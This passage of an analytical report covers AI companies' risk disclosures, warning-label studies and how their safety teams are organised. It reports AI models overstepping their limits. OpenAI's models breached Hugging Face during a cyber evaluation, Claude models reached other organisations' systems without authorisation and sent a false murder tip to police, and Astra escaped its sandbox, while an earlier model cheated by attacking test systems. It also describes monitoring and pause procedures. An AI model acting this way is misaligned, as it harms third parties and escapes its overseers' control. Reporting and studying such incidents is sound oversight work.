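In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so any of the companies could have improved its score a lot by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

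Many of the low scores come from vague wording. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Several companies measure a risk relative to what their competitors are doing, so they could all lower their standards together. Some have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. California's law now requires large developers to publish their reasons for important changes.

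The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a thin framework may still be careful in practice. The nuclear industry has also had decades to work out its rules. But outsiders can't hold a company to precautions it never promised to take.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. For the first edition, in 2023, researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information, and let the companies dispute the results. For the second, in 2024, 14 companies wrote transparency reports. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

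Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The lack of information about use and effects is probably the most serious gap for misinformation, because outsiders cannot see how many people receive a wrong answer or act on it.

### What investors learn

Defenders of financial materiality, the investor-focused standard in American securities law, say it also covers harm to other people, because a company that hurts them will eventually face fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Supporters of impact materiality reply that some harms never cost the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting standards use both tests, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

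Allmendinger and colleagues tested the defenders' claim by comparing AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. They collected 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and the models' labels closely matched those a person gave to samples of each.

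For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and filed again afterwards. The researchers could then check whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so afterwards:

| Outcome | Disclosed before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
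| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the cases, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. That figure still overstates how much companies disclose, because a vague sentence about AI in general can count as disclosure. When the researchers counted any mention of AI harm as a match, 26% of incidents still had no match.

**Disclosure varied widely by type of harm.** Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. The figure was only 2% for what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

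If a company lists many risks, some will match its incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. With the types shuffled, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with the 1% they actually disclosed.

Disclosure of other risks has improved a lot. The share of system failures that companies missed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For discrimination and toxic content that harm whole groups of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% to 96%.

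The most likely explanation is that victims of discrimination can sue, while nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. But the researchers could see only the filings, not what each incident cost, so they can't rule out that some of these harms threatened the company's finances and that it failed to disclose this.

Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the relevant risk before their AI systems injured workers or failed users, perhaps because one incident makes little difference to the finances of companies that large. If so, a financial materiality standard lets the largest companies cause more harm than small ones before they have to disclose it.

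### Two kinds of misinformation

The study classes false or misleading output as a system failure, separate from harm to the information ecosystem. Companies disclosed that risk in at least 58% of such incidents. They disclosed none of the 65 cases of harm to the information ecosystem, and only 2 of the 64 cases involving disinformation or surveillance.

An investor could learn from a filing that a chatbot's mistakes might lead to lawsuits without learning how those mistakes affect the supply of news. Filings also often omit harm to users. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company.

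Companies rarely update their filings to reflect what has gone wrong. Only 1% of 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the product, technology or harm concerned, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

An omission of this kind does not show that a company broke the law, since filings exist to protect investors. The databases also depend on press coverage, so they overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out OpenAI, a private company linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

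### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies might discuss harm to society somewhere other than in their filings. *Unmitigated?* checked this by examining 539 public documents from 200 companies, including annual reports, ethics principles and other material on AI risks. The companies were the world's 100 largest by stock market value and 100 picked at random from the next 900. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant to count as acknowledging it.

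Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that the share among the 1,000 largest was 62%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. They may have missed some documents. They emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

These companies include oil producers and restaurant chains, whose silence about AI is fairly easy to understand. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100 wrote more, acknowledging about eight of the 24 risks on average. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

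Some of that contrast is reasonable. Discrimination is a familiar legal problem that also arises with simple AI tools, whereas misalignment had caused few publicly known accidents when the researchers collected the documents in early 2026. But across all the risks, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship with how severe experts rated it.

Companies apparently disclose little more about misinformation on their websites than in their securities filings. Of the 100 largest companies, 16% acknowledged that AI can produce or spread false information, and 12% acknowledged disinformation and related misuse such as malicious surveillance. None acknowledged that personalised misinformation could leave people without a shared view of reality.

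The researchers chose companies by stock market value, so their sample left out unlisted developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, which was still private at the time. The 15% figure therefore doesn't cover some of the most important companies. Anthropic, for example, had already discussed misalignment at length in its 2025 system card.

At present, 71 of the 100 largest companies describe some precautions, but they rarely say which risk each one addresses, so a reader cannot judge whether the precautions are adequate. *Unmitigated?* recommends that all large companies make this link, and that they report on a small common set of risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in AI.

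### Models used only inside the company

Developers also use powerful models internally, for example to write code or help train other models. A model may do this work for months before the public hears of it. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to tell officials about internal use, but neither specifies exactly what they must report.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions that developers should answer in four areas:

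- **Capabilities:** How do the internal models differ from the ones the public can use, and how much computing power do they get?
- **Usage:** What work do they do, how long do they run without human guidance, and how many of the changes to training systems does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures:** What safeguards apply, and has anyone tried to defeat them?
- **Governance:** Who may use the models, which uses are forbidden, and what happens if a model behaves worryingly?

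One proposal would have developers publish general answers and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The suggested tests include persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its safety framework in 2025.

The main objection is that such disclosures could help competitors. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose sharing such figures only with regulators or with outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. That seems sensible, but the public would not learn how quickly a company was handing its research over to AI.

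### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, publicly reported a security breach before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Two days later, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI had declined to comment and that others had called for more transparency.

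The fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared with a technical report and the findings of METR, a non-profit evaluator. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May and let the test continue.

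The five weeks between the first announcement and the full report were not unreasonable, since a proper investigation takes time. But OpenAI could perhaps have disclosed the missed warning signs sooner. Other developers could have learned most easily from that part of the report, by checking their own tests for similar signs.

OpenAI also changed its explanation of the breach. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company updated from July to September, says that OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The change matters to anyone relying on the disclosure because a security problem calls for better defences around a model, while misalignment is a reason to worry about what the model will do wherever it runs.

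The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Users had no access to it and no system card for it, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover it. Hugging Face, a third party, had no way of knowing that the model existed.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it after noticing the gap while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records, found no other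 case as serious, and said it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic followed this on 9 October with its report on unintended actions, which covers less serious behaviour in tests and internal use. The report describes four kinds of action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state or local government. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the real-world impact was minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

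The Philadelphia police said they were one of the organisations affected. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met company representatives.

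Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company found it in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police.

Reporting deadlines would not have helped much here, because they usually start when a company discovers an incident. California's limit for critical safety incidents is 15 days, so a report nine days after discovery would have been on time. Closer monitoring would have saved far more time. Still, a false tip can waste detectives' time or mislead them about a killing, and Anthropic could have alerted the police with a phone call.

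Anthropic's disclosure quickly prompted a White House mandate on AI reporting, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Both companies disclosed more than they might have. Anthropic searched for incidents and published what it found, and OpenAI admitted that it had overlooked warning signs. Counting disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies' safety, because those that never search their records look safer.

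### What Anthropic's stock market listing added

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to file an S-1, which describes its business and risks to potential investors. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models.

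The statement is much more specific than the usual warning in a securities filing, which is that something might go wrong with AI. Anthropic said that it had met a condition it had written down in advance, and readers can look up what its policy requires as a result.

Investors can sue Anthropic over false statements and half-truths in its S-1, so the company has a strong reason to be careful about what it says there. A developer that stays private can publish the same information, but it does not have to put it in such a filing.

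However, the S-1 is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Faster AI development could make Anthropic more profitable as well as more dangerous, so some potential buyers may have taken the statement as good news. The listing also gives Anthropic little reason to disclose harms that don't cost it money, such as any damage Claude might do to the supply of news.

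## Does disclosure reduce harm?

Disclosure can change how users behave, for example by leading them to check an answer before acting on it. It can also change the company's behaviour, because publicity brings pressure from investors, customers and regulators. The evidence that publicity changes companies is stronger than the evidence that warnings change users, though most of it comes from other industries.

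### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots give far fewer medical disclaimers than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The trend is clear, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from a single model.

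In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% contained a disclaimer, but 85% recommended seeing a professional, which was not counted as a disclaimer. Models made this recommendation in 95% of answers when the question seemed to come from a patient or a relative, and in 66% when it seemed to come from a clinician. An AI model did the counting, and people who checked a sample found such advice somewhat less often.

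So models have not simply become less cautious. A recommendation to see a professional is arguably more useful than a disclaimer, because it gives the user something to do. But if nearly every answer includes that recommendation, it doesn't help the user tell a risky answer from a safe one.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. At present, more serious questions tend to get fewer disclaimers. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines. Whether more disclaimers would help depends on how people respond to them.

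### Less trust, but not better judgment

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards that each described a specific risk and gave an example. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about AI in general.

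However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who saw the cards averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who already knew more about AI did seem to gain confidence from the cards. The cards also made people less keen to use AI instead of a search engine for medical questions, but had no clear effect on whether they would use it for company when lonely.

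Lower trust is useful only if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this with about 400 Americans. They answered difficult questions and could then change their answers after seeing a chatbot's advice, which was often deliberately wrong. Some also saw a reminder to verify the advice.

On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the reminder kept their own answer 56% of the time when the advice was bad, compared with 44% without it. They also followed good advice slightly more often, at 71% compared with 66%. Overall, the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in how well people chose between the advice and their own answer, but it did not significantly raise their scores. It brought no clear overall improvement when people estimated how many objects were in a photograph. People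 might also learn to ignore the reminder if they saw it every day.

A review of the wider literature, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. Explanations made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

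Even a specific warning can fail to protect people from a chatbot's flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

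One possible reason is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The banner also did not make the chatbot seem less understanding, and this apparent understanding may be what gives it influence. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how the model behaves, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side.

### Labels that say "AI"

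Telling people that AI is involved, as the EU now requires in some cases, does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label changed this by only about 0.1 points compared with no label. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

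Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested labels on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Adding a line that said ChatGPT had written a news article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but did not change support for the policy that the article described. The label could also make people doubt accurate reporting.

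A label that reveals what the chatbot is trying to do works much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy:

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that AI was involved | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

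At least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, knew that they were talking to an AI, which is probably why the AI label failed. People who saw the instructions learned things they could not have guessed, including that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal.

This supports the case for making companies disclose hidden political instructions. But the experiment used issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and the effect of the notice might fade as people get used to it. The notice also relies on the company describing its aims honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

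### The implied truth effect

Labelling some false claims can make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. If a platform marks some posts as misleading, readers may assume it has checked the rest and found them true. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

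AI labels can apparently cause a similar problem. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made images, and each group included true and false claims. Labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not.

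But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have taken the label as a judgement of the claim, although it described only the image.

The implied truth effect is one explanation, though the labels may also have distracted people from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. An earlier experiment with headlines found no such side effect. The problem is not a reason to abandon labels altogether. Research described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) suggests that labels saying a post may mislead discourage sharing more than labels saying only that AI was involved. But a company that labels some falsehoods should count any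 extra belief in the unlabelled ones as a harm.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million medical answers, of which 1% are wrong, and that people act on 5% of the wrong ones in a way that harms them. That makes 100,000 wrong answers and 5,000 harms. A general warning leads 10% of the people who would have been harmed to check the answer and find the mistake, which prevents 500 harms. But it also leads 1% of the people who received correct answers, or 99,000 people, to discard them.

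The warning is worth giving if the average harm is at least 198 times as bad as losing a correct answer. A serious overdose easily meets that threshold if the other 198 people only asked a pharmacist an unnecessary question. The threshold is harder to meet if some of them discarded correct advice to go to hospital.

Now suppose the company knows which subjects its chatbot handles badly. It shows the warning on only 5% of answers, and these include half of all the wrong ones. If people react to the warning in the same way as before, the results are:

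| | Warning on every answer | Warning on the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a warning | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Wrong answers among them | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Harms prevented | 500 | 250 |
| Correct answers discarded | 99,000 | 4,500 |
| Correct answers discarded per harm prevented | 198 | 18 |

The targeted warning prevents half as many harms at less than a twentieth of the cost. However, it could also make people trust answers without a warning more, and this "implied truth effect" could cancel the benefit. If people acted harmfully on 5.5% of the wrong answers without a warning, instead of 5%, that would add 250 harms, as many as the warning prevents.

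The example also partly justifies dropping disclaimers as models improve. If only 0.1% of the answers were wrong, a general warning would prevent just 50 harms while losing nearly 100,000 correct answers. Sharma and colleagues found that models that were better at interpreting medical images tended to include fewer disclaimers. But this argument would not justify dropping a warning about a subject on which the model is still unreliable.

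### When publicity changes the company

In 2010 Congress passed a law requiring listed companies that operate American mines to include their safety records in their reports to investors. The government already published those records on a website, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention.

Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), whose study Allmendinger and colleagues cite, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. They found that the requirement reduced injuries by 13% and official citations for safety violations by 11%. The improvement was probably real, because government inspectors issue the citations, even though companies might under-report injuries. Productivity fell by about 0.9%, apparently as a result of the extra safety.

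The UK began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports in 2013. *Unmitigated?* cites a study by Downar and colleagues (2021), which found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The comparison accounts for Europe-wide changes, such as in fuel prices, but it is harder to rule out the effects of other British policies.

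The closest example from AI is an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) later tested new versions in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women.

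That contrast suggests that naming the companies made a difference, although five companies are too few to prove it. The follow-up also used the same set of photographs, so the companies could have improved on the test more than in everyday use. Chatbots' answers about the news also improved after the BBC's audits, but there was no comparison group of chatbots without such publicity, so the answers might have improved anyway as companies released better models.

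### The case against mandatory disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. They mainly mean disclosures intended to help ordinary people make decisions, such as loan documents, medical consent forms and terms of service. Most people do not read these, and many who do cannot use what they learn. Each disclosure might be manageable alone, but people face too many to study them all.

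They think simpler forms do not solve this, because the decisions themselves are still complicated. They also think lawmakers like disclosure because it seems to address a problem, costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work better.

The chatbot experiments largely support the critique of general notices, even though the test favoured the warnings, because the researchers showed them to people who were paid to take part. The critique is weaker against disclosures such as the mine safety reports, which can work if a few investors or journalists read them. But the political objection applies to both, because a government could require a safety report or a warning label and then put off deciding whether a product should be on sale at all.

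**Mandatory disclosure can also make honest statements harder to notice.** Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on what American companies told investors about cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to be breached later, so investors could learn something from the disclosures. The link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it.

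AI disclosures could become uninformative in the same way. Once nearly every company says that its AI might make mistakes, investors learn nothing from the sentence. Other research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Investors may have already taken the risk into account. But the smaller reaction also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, and less reason to prevent incidents.

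### What a useful disclosure looks like

A warning is most likely to help users if it contains new information they can act on immediately. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. A warning that a health chatbot underestimates the severity of asthma attacks should therefore appear when someone asks about asthma, with instructions on what to do. For news, a chatbot could say that it found no recent source, or link to the one it used so readers can check it.

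Publicity seems to work best when it gives outsiders a number they can compare between companies, such as injuries, tonnes of carbon or error rates, rather than a statement that a developer takes misinformation seriously. Regulators could require every large developer to publish its chatbot's error rate on the same regularly changing set of news questions, with results for each language. If outsiders ran the test, companies could not choose questions that suited them, and changing the questions would make it harder to train a model to pass.

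Publishing a number also works only if the people who see it can penalise the company for a bad result. Investors could sell shares in a mining company, and customers could buy face-analysis software elsewhere. People harmed by less reliable news often have no such power over the developer, so publishing error rates would probably help them more if a regulator could also order the company to improve.

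Some harms have no good measure yet. For example, nobody can say how much a chatbot has reduced public trust, so a company cannot be criticised for a bad figure or rewarded for improving it.

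## How are ethics and safety teams organised inside the companies?

At a large AI company, the people who measure a chatbot's error rate, the executives who decide whether to publish it and the engineers who could lower it usually work in different teams. How a company arranges its teams affects which risks they look for, how early they find them and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### The main kinds of team

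Some companies employ a **research group** that studies harms and publishes papers about them. Google's ethical AI lab was probably the best-known example until Google fired its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the winter of 2020–21. Researchers in these groups can study problems that no product manager has asked about, and they warn people outside the company when they publish. But they rarely control products, so product managers can ignore them, and their employer may object to what they write. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that Gebru had refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Critics had also accused Facebook of steering its ethics team away from topics like misinformation, for fear of slowing the company's growth.

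A **central responsible AI office** writes rules for the whole company and checks products against them. At Sony, product teams must send the Ethics Office information about the AI products they are building. Alice Xiang, who leads Sony's work on AI ethics, said the process starts before anyone writes code. An office like this can hold every product to the same standard, but it relies on the information that product teams send. Representatives inside those teams can help by spotting problems that this information misses. At Salesforce, some ethics staff work closely with particular parts of the business, and people from other teams regularly work with the ethics staff.

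**Embedded specialists** belong to the product team. They hear about plans early, when changes are still easy to make and they can ask whether the product should exist at all. However, they may report to a manager whose job is to launch the product.

**Trust and safety staff** at OpenAI write its usage policies, monitor use of its models, act against people who break the rules, and pass on what they learn to teams working on future models, according to OpenAI (2025). They see harms that laboratory tests would not have predicted, but usually only after someone has suffered them.

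A **severe-risk team** tests new models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in 2023, also tries to forecast abilities that models don't have yet. A team like this has a better chance of delaying a launch than trust and safety staff because it works earlier. But it is less likely to notice harms that are common but not catastrophic, such as bad advice about medicines.

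An **executive review committee** may sit above these teams. It weighs their evidence and either advises the chief executive or makes the decision itself. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a committee made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its top lawyer. Such a committee can settle disagreements between teams, but it has only the information they give it.

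A **board committee or trust** can oversee the executives. A board can overrule a chief executive, which no employee can do. But its members don't run the tests, and they may learn of a problem only if the executives they are supposed to supervise tell them.

No single one of these teams handles all misinformation. At OpenAI, safety researchers work on how reliable the models are, which includes false answers, while platform safety staff are better placed to catch disinformation networks. The company's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk until 2025. In May 2026 the company announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the first, it covers harmful manipulation. But when OpenAI described the Preparedness team in August, it mentioned research leaders for hacking, biological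 and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and none for manipulation, so another team may now be responsible for that risk.

### Following one model to release

OpenAI published several accounts of a model called Astra before releasing it, so outsiders can follow most of the steps that led to its release. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out who is supposed to do what.

OpenAI first ran automated benchmarks and had experts assess how well Astra could attack a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

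On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. In later tests, Astra broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Under the framework, staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. For Astra, the protections included training the model to refuse more hacking requests. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of their requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

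The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, then judges how much risk remains and recommends what to do. The group cannot veto a release, because the company's top leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions. Employees who disagree can use a whistleblower policy, but Stelling and colleagues found no promise in the framework to protect them from retaliation.

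OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's standard for release. It initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In its account of 1 September, the company did not name who approved the decision or say whether the board committee had reviewed it. Those details matter because "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement, and someone keen to launch might judge it differently from someone who is not.

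OpenAI has a separate procedure for stopping a model during training. Automated monitors watch for activity such as unauthorised access or data theft, and page the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

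This gives ordinary staff more power than they have over a release. The activity stops unless they can show the alarm was wrong, so they don't have to prove the model is dangerous. But the procedure covers only what the monitors detect, so it would not help an employee who thought the whole project was moving too fast.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other heavily regulated companies often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". At an AI company, they would work roughly like this:

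1. **Operating teams** build and release the models. They are responsible for the risks they create and for the everyday work of reducing them.
2. **Risk oversight** staff set limits, check the operating teams' work and challenge their decisions. Launching products is not part of their job.
3. **Internal auditors** check whether the operating teams and the risk staff are doing what they are supposed to do. They normally report to the board, so that executives cannot easily bury their findings.

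Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines. The operating team should test for such errors and fix them. The risk oversight team should check whether the test questions were hard enough and object to the launch if the error rate is too high. Months later, an auditor might pick several launches at random and find that the operating team skipped the test for two, or that nobody in risk oversight read the results.

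**Internal audit is the line most often missing from the companies' frameworks.** Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, seven scored zero on it, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine the risks or only check whether staff followed the procedure.

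Risk oversight is also weak. No company had clearly set up a central team to coordinate all its work on AI risk, and eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored highest because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the company's compliance with its own policy. This puts the officer in both the first and second lines, which is not ideal because the officer may have to judge their own decision to approve a risky release.

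Some of the missing lines of defence may exist but be undocumented, since auditors at Meta and Amazon may look at AI even though the frameworks don't mention it. The lines of defence model may also lead engineers to treat safety as somebody else's job. But of all the areas Stelling and colleagues scored, governance had the biggest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. Companies could close much of that gap by copying methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas nobody yet has a good way to measure some of the risks from AI.

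Signatories to Europe's Code of Practice similarly promise to define who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks at every level of the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they should also let staff challenge decisions about those risks internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model for companies to adapt, includes a section on defining these responsibilities and giving the people who hold them enough resources.

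### How five companies compare

The table below shows what Stelling and colleagues found in five companies' frameworks. The governance score covers decision-making, advice, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness about all of these.

| Company | Who advises and decides | Who can check them | What is unclear | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
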